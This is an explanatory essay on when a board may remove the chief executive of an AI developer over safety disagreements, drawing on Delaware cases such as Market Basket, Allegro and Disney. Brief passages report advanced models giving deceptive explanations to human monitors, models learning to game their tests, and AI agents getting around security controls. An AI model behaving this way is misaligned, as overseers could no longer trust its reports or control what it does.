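# When a board may remove a chief executive over safety disagreements

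## The decision and who makes it

A company's board of directors governs it, and the chief executive runs it from day to day. In most companies, the board appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Boards usually do so over poor results, a scandal or a failed strategy. At companies that build advanced AI systems, the directors and the chief executive may also disagree in good faith about how dangerous a system is and what precautions it needs, and this disagreement is a new possible ground for removal.

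In the simplest case, the directors of an AI developer think the company should not train its next model, or should not release one it has finished. The chief executive has read the same test results and thinks the company should go ahead. Nobody has lied, broken a rule or ignored a vote. Can the directors remove the chief executive over this disagreement, and if so, should they?

Staff and managers are already having similar arguments. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources at or near the two companies. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the debate covers whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, and others want training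 to stop. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reported that researchers and executives were on different sides of the question. These accounts rest on anonymous sources. An employee who loses the argument can only complain or resign, whereas directors have authority over the chief executive.

### Boards, directors and officers

Delaware law matters here because many American companies, including OpenAI's operating company, are incorporated there. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document, or charter) provides otherwise. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a short commentary in an open legal casebook, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law.

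A director is a member of the board. Directors act together, normally by majority vote at a meeting, and a single director has no general power to give the chief executive orders. An officer holds an executive post, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. The bylaws (the company's internal rules) or a board resolution set the officer's duties.

Chief executives are often also directors, but the two posts are filled differently. Stockholders elect the directors, and under the Delaware Code a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. The exceptions mostly concern boards with staggered terms and directors elected by one class of shares. The board ordinarily appoints the chief executive. So when a board dismisses a chief executive who is also a director, the dismissal does not remove them from the board.

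Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas maker of software for energy traders, and ran it for 28 years. On 1 November 2012 the other four directors voted to replace him as chief executive with Raymond Hood, one of the four. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, Laster (2013), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, held that Klaassen could not challenge his removal as chief executive. Laster also held that Klaassen was still a director, even though a stockholders' agreement reserved his board seat for the chief executive.

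Jacobs (2014), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development*, recounted that Klaassen joined the board's audit and compensation committees within two months of his removal as chief executive. He commented on his successor's employment agreement and helped vet candidates for his successor's management team. He also wrote to ExxonMobil, a major customer, that the company had become dysfunctional. In June 2013 he used his shares, which carried most of the votes in the company, to sign papers to remove two of the directors who had voted him out. The Court of Chancery upheld one of those removals and let him fill one empty seat with his own candidate.

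At an AI developer, a chief executive who is dismissed over a model may still be a director and vote when the board next discusses that model. If he also has founder control, meaning enough votes to choose or replace the directors, he may replace those who dismissed him.

### Whose interests the directors serve

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who want to stop a profitable release may weigh the interests of other groups only so far as that advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note. A director worried about a dangerous model can often argue that stopping its release serves stockholders, since accidents bring lawsuits, scrutiny from regulators and lost customers. That argument is weaker where the people harmed will never be able to trace the harm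 to the company.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits for it to pursue. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), a Delaware court held in July 2026 that such directors need not maximise stockholder value even when they approve a change of control. Such a director can therefore treat danger to outsiders as a reason in its own right.

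The duty is easy to meet, though. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Outsiders gain no claim of their own against the directors. Stockholders can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Under these rules, a board is fairly safe if it sides with its most cautious member, and usually also if it sides with the chief executive.

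A nonprofit's board answers to a stated purpose, not to stockholders expecting a return. A nonprofit can also govern a business by controlling who sits on the business's board. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), an article about the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, recounts that the company started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control of that arm. On paper the mission came before the investors, but the company still needed someone to pay for training its models, and any funder was going to have views on how it was run.

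### Permitted, justified and required

"May the board remove the chief executive?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Removal is permitted if the board has the legal power to do it, justified if using that power is the right choice, and required if failing to use it would breach a duty.

Delaware courts already distinguish between having a power and using it properly. The leading recent example is *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), in which the directors of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, had dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in September 2025. Laster applied an old principle that courts test corporate action twice, once against the technical rules and once against the duties of people who hold power on others' behalf. By trial, nobody disputed that the directors had followed the technical rules. Demoulas argued that they had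 acted in bad faith, but he had the burden of proof and did not meet it.

A dismissal can pass both tests and still be unwise. Courts judge directors by a more forgiving standard than the one directors should hold themselves to, largely through the business judgment rule, a presumption in favour of informed directors who act in good faith and have no conflicting interest. In Laster's words, "Only time will tell whether their decisions turn out well." The law also limits inaction, since directors who consciously disregard their responsibilities act in bad faith. But directors can have a duty to respond to a danger without having a duty to fire someone.

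A board may be permitted to remove a chief executive without being required to or justified in doing so. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer has five directors, and its bylaws let a majority dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason. In tests, a new model has sometimes hidden what it was doing. Three directors want to hold it back for six months. The chief executive wants to release it next week but promises to respect a vote. Removal is permitted but not required. It is also hard to justify, because the directors can get what they want with an override, a vote that blocks the release and leaves the chief executive in office.

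Now suppose the chief executive loses the vote but releases the model anyway, criminals start using it to break into hospital networks, and he refuses to withdraw it. The board's legal power has not changed, but removal now looks justified. Directors who know this and do nothing are probably in breach of duty, though they might meet that duty by suspending him and ordering the staff to shut the model down. If the charter had reserved his dismissal to the stockholders, and he held most of the votes, removal could be justified even though the board had no power to remove him.

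### Four kinds of dispute

The hypothetical chief executive at first only disagreed, but later defied a vote. Whether a board may remove a chief executive depends largely on which of these has happened, and people in the middle of a dispute sometimes confuse the two.

A *safety disagreement* is a good-faith dispute over how dangerous a course of action is or what precautions it needs. The argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI seems to be at least partly an example. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining (the first, long stage of training) of a recent model to strengthen security. By the companies' own account,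 some delay is acceptable, and the dispute is over how much. Some employees suspect that executives will put profit first, and if they are right, the executives are not acting in good faith.

*Defiance* is a refusal to carry out a board decision or a safety rule that the company has adopted. Say the board of an AI developer votes to keep a model in-house until outside testers have finished, and the chief executive gives a large customer access the following week. The directors then have a complaint against him even if he is right about the model. A real case occurred at Market Basket, a grocery chain. The directors wanted to hear from Demoulas's management team and sent him a list of four executives he could bring to a meeting, but he brought nobody. Laster found that Demoulas was good at running the business, and the directors did not dismiss him over its results.

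*Concealment* means withholding or misstating facts that the board needs to judge safety. 中国企业家杂志 retells an allegation from Hao's book that comes close. After OpenAI settled its 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI believed that Microsoft had obtained more access to the technology than Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described to them. This is one side's belief, and the people who felt misled were Altman's colleagues rather than the board. It would be concealment if a chief executive knowingly understated such access to a board that was deciding whether a deal was safe.

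A chief executive can also misinform the board by honest mistake. At Allegro, Klaassen would lead the directors to expect a good quarter, then tell them after it closed that the company had missed its target. Laster described him as unable to work out how his own business was doing. The chief executive of an AI developer could make the same kind of mistake with a better excuse, since the model itself may be producing misleading evidence.

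*Personal misconduct* is wrongdoing unrelated to how the company handles danger. If the chief executive of an AI developer bills family holidays to the company, the board has a reason to act that doesn't depend on its view of the model. Misconduct can therefore serve as a pretext for removing a chief executive over a safety disagreement, or look like one.

When someone is dismissed after raising safety concerns, the two sides often disagree about the reason. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute this, saying that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and that they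 had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. A board that dismisses a chief executive should expect the same dispute, with someone far better connected than these employees.

### Why AI developers raise the question sharply

Directors in any industry can disagree with a chief executive over risk, but with AI, much of the harm may affect people outside the company, who have no vote in it. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes recent incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got around security controls and reached real-world systems. Some of the harm is also irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published or undo a break-in.

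The evidence about a model's safety is poor. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to game the tests. Sources also told Mills that some of the most advanced internal models give deceptive explanations that satisfy human monitors. A clean result may therefore mean that the model is safe or that it has learned how to pass, so a director and a chief executive can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from it. Waiting for proof is also risky, because the proof may come in the form of an accident.

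Employees, customers and investors can also force a board to reverse its decision if they side with the chief executive. When an earlier Market Basket board fired Demoulas in 2014, employees walked out and customers boycotted the stores. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and Demoulas was back in charge before the end of the year. An AI developer may be even more vulnerable to this pressure, because its researchers hold much of its expertise and its investors pay for its computing. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. By then Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, had signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return.

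## What the law lets a board do

Delaware judges demand very few reasons from directors who dismiss a chief executive, though employees and investors may demand more. The directors need enough votes at a properly held meeting and an honest belief that the dismissal is good for the company. They do not have to show that the chief executive lied, broke a rule or ran the business badly.

### Where the power comes from

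A board's power to remove a chief executive rests on two sections of Delaware's General Corporation Law. Section 141(a) puts a corporation under the direction of its board. Under Section 142, the bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve, and the board fills vacancies that the bylaws do not cover. Section 142 mentions the removal of officers, but not who may remove them.

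In *Gorman v. Salamone*, a Court of Chancery judgment, Noble (2015) used section 141(a) to fill that gap. He reasoned that directors manage a company largely by deciding who should run it from day to day, and he found it hard to see how a board could set long-term strategy without control over who was chief executive. An AI developer's board would have the same difficulty, because a vote to train models more slowly would not achieve much if the directors could not replace the person who has to carry it out.

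Bylaws often also state the board's power to remove the chief executive. Market Basket's let the board do so without cause, that is, without proving any of the faults an employment contract might list.

### The two Market Basket removals

Market Basket has removed Arthur T. Demoulas from his job twice. Laster described both removals in his judgment of 20 April 2026, which followed a three-day trial with nearly 500 exhibits.

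Demoulas became chief executive of Market Basket in 2008, and in 2012 he told the directors that the company had room for one boss. Two branches of the family shared the company uneasily until June 2014, when a relative who had usually backed him sided with his cousins' branch and gave it a majority of the shares. The cousins replaced two directors, and the new board fired him for failing to give it information and to meet with its members. During the walkout and boycott that followed, many suppliers refused to fill orders, and the company came close to bankruptcy. According to Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling*, the walkout lasted six weeks and the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire became involved in the talks. His removal ended when the cousins sold their shares to him and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, which the buyers borrowed.

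After the buyout, Demoulas came into conflict with his own branch of the family. His sisters together own 60% of the company and he owns 28%, according to NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026). The sisters felt shut out, and between 2019 and 2023 they used their votes to put three outsiders on the five-member board: Steve Collins, who ran an investment firm, Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, and Michael Keyes, who worked in property. Demoulas refused to meet Collins or Hachigian before they joined. Afterwards he would not give them his mobile number and told them he did not use email or text messages.

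In August 2024 the three outside directors asked Demoulas for five things. They wanted him to provide forward-looking budgets, get the board's approval before committing the company to any project above $10 million, and bring the heads of the main business areas to board meetings. They also wanted the company not to celebrate the 2014 walkout, and they wanted him to help find a qualified successor who was not one of his children. Laster found that these were proposals, not orders, though the directors could expect Demoulas to make a real effort. The court upheld his removal even though he had for the most part ignored requests, which is less serious than disobeying a board vote.

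Little changed after the list. A publicity campaign about the 2014 walkout went ahead within days. In November the directors learned of a new site in Maine minutes before the public did. At a meeting in January 2025 Demoulas pounded the table, then asked each director whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong performance. Two said they would, depending on the circumstances. In March the three outsiders replaced Bill Shea, his closest friend on the board, as chair. Demoulas called them hostile and incompetent and walked out.

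The following month Collins and Hachigian heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides if anything happened to him. Without telling the board, Demoulas also had the company pay $15 million in bonuses to thank employees for their support in 2014. The three directors concluded that he was preparing for another fight. In May they formed an executive committee with the board's full powers and left Shea off it because they expected him to warn Demoulas. The committee suspended Demoulas with pay, along with several of his relatives and allies, while a law firm investigated.

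Demoulas fought back. His spokesperson's firm set up a website that published contact details for the directors and the sisters, who then received death threats. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than twenty-five company properties to rally employees. On 2 September the law firm reported that Demoulas had refused to take basic steps to comply with reasonable requests, and that he had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. Mediation failed, and on 9 September the board voted unanimously to dismiss him without cause. By then the sisters had removed Shea, so the three outsiders were the whole board. They asked a court to confirm the dismissal, and Demoulas counterclaimed.

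### How closely a court looks

By trial, both sides accepted that the votes were technically valid, so the remaining question was whether the directors had breached their duties. The answer depends heavily on which of Delaware's three standards of review applies, because the standard sets how closely the judge examines the decision.

By default, courts apply the business judgment rule, which presumes in the directors' favour. Unless the challenger rebuts that presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning one logical way to pursue the company's aims. Laster quoted an earlier judgment's description of this test as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates."

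Enhanced scrutiny is the middle standard. Judges apply it in certain recurring situations, such as the sale of a company, where circumstances can subtly distort even independent directors' judgment and the directors are also intruding on stockholders' rights. The judge asks whether the directors had a reasonable aim, whether they pursued it in a reasonable way and whether the means fitted the aim. Laster found none of those situations at Market Basket. He also noted that decisions about a chief executive's pay fall outside enhanced scrutiny because they do not intrude on stockholders' rights, even though directors may find it hard to refuse the executive.

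Entire fairness is the strictest standard. The directors must prove that the transaction was fair in both process and price, and an honest belief that it was fair is not enough.

To have his case judged under the entire fairness standard instead of the business judgment rule, Demoulas had to prove that at least two of the three directors had a conflict of interest, failed to take due care or acted in bad faith. If he had proved this, he would have won, because the directors had not tried to prove that suspending him was entirely fair.

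Bad faith means intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests. The motive can be greed, revenge, pride, or loyalty to one group of stockholders at the expense of the rest. Demoulas argued that the three directors were working for his sisters, and he had some evidence. Hachigian had told the sisters' children that it was their decision who ran the company. After the dismissal, one sister, Frances, thanked Hachigian for "going the distance with us." Hachigian had also deleted from the draft minutes a remark in which Demoulas sounded open to compromise, an edit that Laster called questionable.

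Laster held that none of this was enough, because directors may consult large stockholders and take their quarrels into account, provided they decide for themselves what is good for the company. The directors' patience also counted in their favour. When Frances pressed for stronger action in 2023, Hachigian asked her to wait until he had met Demoulas again.

Demoulas also argued that the suspension was the decision the court should examine. He said it had forced him to defend his reputation, and that the directors had then used his defence as grounds to dismiss him. Laster examined the suspension, but Demoulas still lost.

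Suppose an AI developer's board dismisses its chief executive because a majority thinks a new model is too dangerous to release. He sues, citing test results that suggest the model is safe. Under the business judgment rule, the judge would not need to decide who is right about the model. The chief executive would have to prove that most of the directors had a conflict, had not properly informed themselves or did not honestly believe that removing him served the company. Any of these would be hard to prove about a director who had read the test results and drawn a different conclusion.

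Market Basket supports a slow removal better than a sudden one. *There's Only One Boss*, a note on the case by the law firm Goodwin, advises boards that process often decides the outcome, and these directors could point to years of attempted cooperation and a written list. The legal test requires neither, but a long record makes good faith easy to believe. A board that dismissed its chief executive after one weekend of argument would have the same presumption in its favour in court, but much less evidence to support it.

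### Good results and unverified rumours

Demoulas based much of his case on being good at the job, which nobody really denied. In 2024 Collins graded him in writing, giving him an A for running the business, a B for payments to stockholders and a D for a group of items that included communication, succession and his handling of the family. That April the board unanimously gave him a bonus and a raise, and nobody mentioned any problem with how he treated the directors. Demoulas took this to mean that his position was secure.

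But Laster considered running the business well only one part of a chief executive's job. The directors could rationally believe that someone else could run Market Basket, that Demoulas's bad relations with the majority owners might lead to another crisis like the one in 2014, and that it was better to settle the succession soon. By the same reasoning, record revenue would not prevent an AI company's board from dismissing its chief executive.

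The directors had only weak evidence of a planned walkout when they suspended Demoulas. One source was Michael, Frances's son, who ran several of the company's food departments and did not say where the reports came from. Demoulas said that Michael wanted to advance his own career. The other was a recently retired executive who had heard the same thing. Hachigian admitted at trial that he could not judge whether the reports were credible and had not tried to verify them.

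Laster answered that the rules of evidence do not apply in a boardroom. Gathering information takes time and money, and how much to gather before acting is a business judgment. The directors also had reason to take the rumours seriously, because the 2014 walkout had nearly bankrupted the company. If two engineers told an AI developer's board that the chief executive was about to give a customer access to a model the board had not cleared, Laster's reasoning suggests that the directors could suspend him that day and investigate afterwards.

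Suspension with pay is easier to reverse than dismissal, and the Market Basket directors waited for the investigators' report before they dismissed Demoulas. The investigation was not very independent, because Quinn Emanuel, the firm that carried it out, was already acting for the three directors and later represented them at trial. Demoulas and his lawyers never disputed the report's conclusions, so the firm's work was not rigorously tested.

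Demoulas chose not to appeal, so Delaware's Supreme Court will not review Laster's reasoning in this case. Laster held that the removal was valid and left open whether it was wise. CBS News' headline, *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*, therefore overstates the ruling. Demoulas's spokesperson understated it in a statement that Boston 25 News carried, describing it as confined to the narrow issue of whether the board had the authority to remove him. The trial was about whether the directors had used their authority in good faith.

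### How a removal can fail

A chief executive who can prove bad faith or a conflict of interest has a much better chance in court. Suppose an AI developer's three outside directors vote to dismiss the chief executive, supposedly over safety, and two of them own large stakes in a rival that would gain from the resulting delay. Because most of the directors who voted stand to gain, the judge would probably apply the entire fairness standard, and the directors would have to prove that the dismissal was fair. If only one of the three owned such a stake, the business judgment rule would normally still protect the decision. A director with no money at stake can still act in bad faith, for example by settling a grudge with a safety report he does not believe.

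A defective meeting can invalidate a removal even when the directors' motives are good. Directors must act as a board, and a private agreement among a majority of them does not count as a vote. Laster recounted the case of Fogel, the chairman and chief executive of U.S. Energy. Three independent directors agreed among themselves to dismiss him and told him before a scheduled meeting that they had lost faith in him. He replied that they could not fire him, and left. That evening one of them phoned to tell him he had been dismissed. In 2007 the Court of Chancery found that no board meeting had taken place and that Fogel therefore still had his job.

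A board also risks having its decision cancelled if it uses deception. In *Bäcker v. Palisades* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2021), a founder wanted to regain the post of chief executive. After another director resigned, he and his father held two of the three filled board seats, but they needed the third director to attend for a quorum, the minimum number for a valid vote. The founder let it appear that the meeting would consider the new chief executive's proposals. Once it began, he and his father dismissed the new chief executive and gave the founder the job. The court upheld a ruling that let the other side cancel these actions. Judges have disagreed about how much warning a chief executive who is also a director should get, but a board plainly may not lie to get a quorum.

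Even a valid removal can be expensive. If the board dismisses a chief executive without cause, his employment contract may entitle him to severance pay or to keep shares that he would otherwise lose. The board can still remove him, but if it does so over an honest disagreement, it should expect to pay what the contract promises. The type of lawsuit that the Market Basket directors brought settles who holds an office. What the company owes a removed executive is usually a separate dispute, and an executive who wins it receives money rather than reinstatement.

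### What stockholders and founders can block

John Gorman could vote a majority of the shares in Westech, a Texas financial company, and he wanted to remove its chief executive, Gary Salamone. In July 2014 he used his votes to adopt a bylaw that let stockholders remove and replace officers. He then dismissed Salamone, made himself chief executive and gave his old board seat to another man.

Noble held that the bylaw was invalid. Stockholders can use bylaws to regulate how a board makes decisions, but not to make business decisions for it, and dismissing a chief executive is a business decision. The bylaw also required the board to carry out any removal immediately, which might have forced directors to act against their duties. Stockholders with enough votes can usually still get a chief executive dismissed by electing new directors who are willing to do it, as the Demoulas cousins did in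 2014, but those directors must make up their own minds.

A founder may also want to prevent a removal. Lowry Baldwin co-founded an insurance business, BRP, and took it public in 2019. By contract, the company needed his approval to hire, dismiss or replace its chief executive for as long as he and his allies owned at least 10% of the shares. By the time a stockholder sued in 2023, the group's share of the votes had fallen from about 70% to 23%, but the board still could not dismiss the chief executive, Baldwin's son Trevor, without Baldwin's approval.

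Laster (2024) held in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* that Baldwin's veto over officers conflicted with both section 141(a) and section 142. After the lawsuit began, Baldwin promised to approve anything that all eight independent directors supported. Laster accepted that this cured the conflict with section 141(a), because Delaware courts tolerate limits on how a board decides more readily than limits on what it may decide. The promise did not cure the conflict with section 142, so the veto was still invalid.

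Delaware's legislature soon changed part of this by adding section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law. Since August 2024, that section has let a corporation agree by contract with its stockholders not to take specified actions without their consent. It expressly overrides section 141(a) but not section 142. Section 141(a) alone therefore no longer defeats a veto like Baldwin's, but a contract term is still unenforceable if Delaware law would forbid it in the company's charter. A founder's contractual veto over his own dismissal is therefore more likely to survive a challenge than it was in May 2024, but it is not certain to. Directors of an AI developer who are considering removing its chief executive need to read the company's agreements with its founders and investors as well as its bylaws.

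### Public benefit corporations, nonprofits and other jurisdictions

A Delaware public benefit corporation falls under the same statute as Market Basket, so its board has the same power to dismiss the chief executive, but what counts as a proper purpose is different. If a director of an ordinary corporation admits that she voted to protect the public, however much that harmed the company, the chief executive can argue that she acted in bad faith. A director of a public benefit corporation has a better answer to that charge, because she must balance outsiders' interests with the stockholders'.

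A nonprofit incorporated in Delaware normally follows the same basic rules, though its charter can change them. It has no stockholders. Some nonprofits have voting members who elect the board, but in many the directors choose their own successors, so nobody can replace them as the Demoulas sisters replaced Shea. The state attorney general is the main outside supervisor and can act if directors abandon the charity's purpose.

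A nonprofit that is the controlling stockholder of a Delaware corporation is in the same position as Gorman. It can choose the corporation's directors, but unless the charter gives it more power, it has to leave dismissing the chief executive to them. If the nonprofit instead controls a limited liability company, a more flexible form, the operating agreement mostly determines who can dismiss whom.

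Other American states generally give boards similar freedom. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted in some form, lets a board remove an officer at any time with or without cause. California lets a board remove officers at will, subject to any rights under the officers' contracts.

German law is much stricter. A stock corporation's supervisory board appoints the management board for terms of up to five years and can remove a member early only for good cause. The statute's examples are a gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly and a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting, unless the shareholders' reasons were plainly arbitrary. A supervisory board that merely disagreed with its chief executive about a model would need a comparably serious reason to remove him early, or it would have to wait for his term to end.

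## Why disagreement alone is held to be too little

Delaware law allows a board to remove a chief executive merely because its members disagree with him in good faith about safety, since Laster upheld the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas without requiring the directors to prove any fault. People often say, however, that directors should have a further reason, such as defiance, concealment or a danger too serious to leave in his hands. That view does describe how employment contracts determine who pays for a dismissal, how judges respond when someone asks them to remove an executive, and how many directors think they ought to behave.

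### What counts as cause

Many chief executives' contracts list what counts as cause for dismissal, and a company that dismisses an executive for a listed cause usually owes little beyond pay already earned.

An *Executive Employment Agreement* in the contract database Law Insider defines cause in a fairly typical way. Cause includes a conviction for a serious crime, fraud, theft, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct that does the company material economic harm. It also includes a wilful or continued failure to carry out the board's reasonable and lawful directions, but only after the board has complained in writing and given the executive at least thirty days to fix the problem. An honest disagreement with the board doesn't fit any of these.

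Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer has this contract. If he argues against delaying a model, loses the vote and carries out the delay, the board has no cause. If he ignores the vote, the board may have cause, but thirty days to cure a failure works better for a late budget than for a dangerous release. He could give customers access on Monday, receive the board's letter on Tuesday and withdraw the model three weeks later, claiming to have cured the failure. If he had published the model for anyone to copy, he could not cure the failure at all. Some other executives' contracts address this by allowing the thirty days only for breaches that the executive can cure.

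The negligence clause has a different gap, because it covers only harm to the company and its affiliates. A reckless release that injured other people but made the company money would fall outside it, at least until lawsuits over the injuries harmed the company.

A cure period normally delays only the company's right to dismiss the chief executive without severance. Directors who can't wait a month can suspend him, or dismiss him without cause and pay the severance.

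The cost of removing a chief executive varies a great deal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists severance contracts among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would each receive up to 24 months of base salary in specified circumstances. At a base salary of $1.38 million a year, that is at most about $2.8 million each. They would also get some health cover and receive some of their shares earlier than scheduled.

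Those shares can be worth far more than the salary. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that if Anthropic dismissed its finance chief, Krishna Rao, without cause, he would receive a year's salary (now $1.25 million), health payments and some extra shares. A separate provision, which applies only in certain circumstances around a change of control, would have released share options worth about $134 million at the end of 2025.

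Rao would get the same severance if he left for "good reason". In executive contracts, that phrase usually covers resigning after the company has cut the executive's pay or authority. So if a board takes decisions about model releases away from its chief executive to avoid dismissing him, he may be able to resign and collect the severance anyway.

### Michael Ovitz at Disney

In October 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood talent agent, as its president, one level below Michael Eisner, the chief executive. Fourteen months later Eisner dismissed him without cause, and Disney owed him about $130 million, roughly $38 million in cash and the rest mostly in share options. Disney could have avoided paying under his five-year contract only if he had committed gross negligence or malfeasance.

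Shareholders sued, arguing among other things that Disney had cause to dismiss Ovitz and had paid him needlessly. They lost after a 37-day trial and again on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court (*In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*, 2006). The trial judge found no support for their accusations that Ovitz had disobeyed Eisner, lied habitually and broken the rules on expenses and gifts. Many of Ovitz's projects had failed, often because his philosophy was the opposite of Eisner's, but that did not make him insubordinate. "But different does not mean wrong," the judge wrote, adding that total agreement inside an organisation is often a greater threat than a range of opinions.

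That is close to the doctrine about safety disagreements, but the judge was deciding whether Disney had to pay Ovitz. Nobody doubted that Disney could remove him, since its charter let the board remove any officer at any time, with or without cause.

Eisner had tried hard to avoid the bill. He twice asked Sanford Litvack, Disney's top lawyer, whether there was cause to fire Ovitz. Litvack disliked Ovitz and had refused to report to him, but he answered both times that there was none. He also thought it would be unethical to threaten Ovitz with dismissal for cause to bargain him down, since Disney would eventually have to admit that it had no cause and might then be sued.

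The Delaware Supreme Court also held that a company does not waste its money by paying what a contract requires, unless the contract was wasteful when the company signed it. So directors who dismiss a chief executive over an honest disagreement run little legal risk from paying what the company owes him.

Claiming cause without good grounds is riskier. In October 2022 Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed its chief executive and three other senior executives the same day. Peers reports in *Musk Fired Executives For ‘Cause,’ In Apparent Attempt to Avoid Payouts* that he fired them "for cause", apparently to save tens of millions of dollars in severance and shares. The executives sued, and the two sides later settled. A board that relabelled a safety disagreement as misconduct would have the same trouble. It would have to prove the misconduct, and the dispute would shift from the model to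 the chief executive's character.

### Asking a court to remove an executive

Someone who can't persuade the board may ask a judge to intervene. A provision of the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery remove directors, but not officers. A court must first have convicted the director of a felony, or found the director disloyal, in connection with duties to the company. The Court of Chancery must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that the company would suffer irreparable harm without the removal.

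A court can also appoint a custodian to run a company or break a deadlock. A divided board justifies this only if the directors can't reach the votes they need, the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result, and the stockholders can't end the division themselves. Courts can also appoint a receiver to take control of a company's property, usually because the company is insolvent. They appoint one for a solvent company only in emergencies, such as fraud or gross mismanagement that threatens great and immediate loss.

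The case of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, shows how severe a conflict usually has to be before a court intervenes. Its two founders ran it together, controlled the stock about equally and fought over almost everything. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery appointed a custodian to sell the company, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017.

Suppose the four directors of an AI developer split two against two over whether to release a model. A court asked to appoint a custodian would expect the stockholders to elect a fifth director if they could. The injury would also have to be to the business, so a model that mainly endangered outsiders would be a weak ground for appointing a custodian.

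Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles. OpenAI replied that he was trying to undermine a competitor of xAI, his own AI company.

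The trial began in April 2026. Former directors testified about their dismissal of Altman in 2023, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that existential risk from AI was outside the scope of the trial. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had done anything to justify his removal, or whether a court should order it.

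Judges are reluctant to second-guess decisions to remove a chief executive largely because choosing executives is the board's job, so their reluctance is a poor reason for a board to avoid making such a decision.

### How much the chief executive knows

If neither contracts nor courts prevent a board from acting on a disagreement, the case for restraint must rest on practical arguments. One is that the chief executive knows more than the directors. He works on the company's problems all week, while an outside director may read only a summary before a quarterly meeting. If a model fails a test for deception and he says the test was faulty, he may be right, and the directors may not know enough about the subject to tell.

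A chief executive's expertise is a better reason to question him further before acting than to accept his answers. The people who know most about a model's safety are often the researchers who tested it, and directors can question them directly. Companies also tend to pay chief executives largely in shares, which may gain value from a successful release. According to NDTV Profit, stock and option awards made up about $13.3 million of Dario Amodei's nearly $18 million in pay for 2025. Directors should know about this incentive when they rely on a chief executive's expertise, though it does not make his judgment wrong.

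The disagreement may also be about values rather than facts. Suppose everyone on the board agrees that a release has a 1% chance of helping criminals disable a hospital network. Whether to take that risk depends on how much strangers' safety should count against the company's growth, and running a company doesn't give anyone special authority on that question. In a public benefit corporation, the directors have a legal duty to balance the two themselves.

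### Bad news and friendly boards

A low threshold for removal may also leave the board knowing less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the board both advises and monitors a chief executive who prefers some projects that are not best for shareholders.

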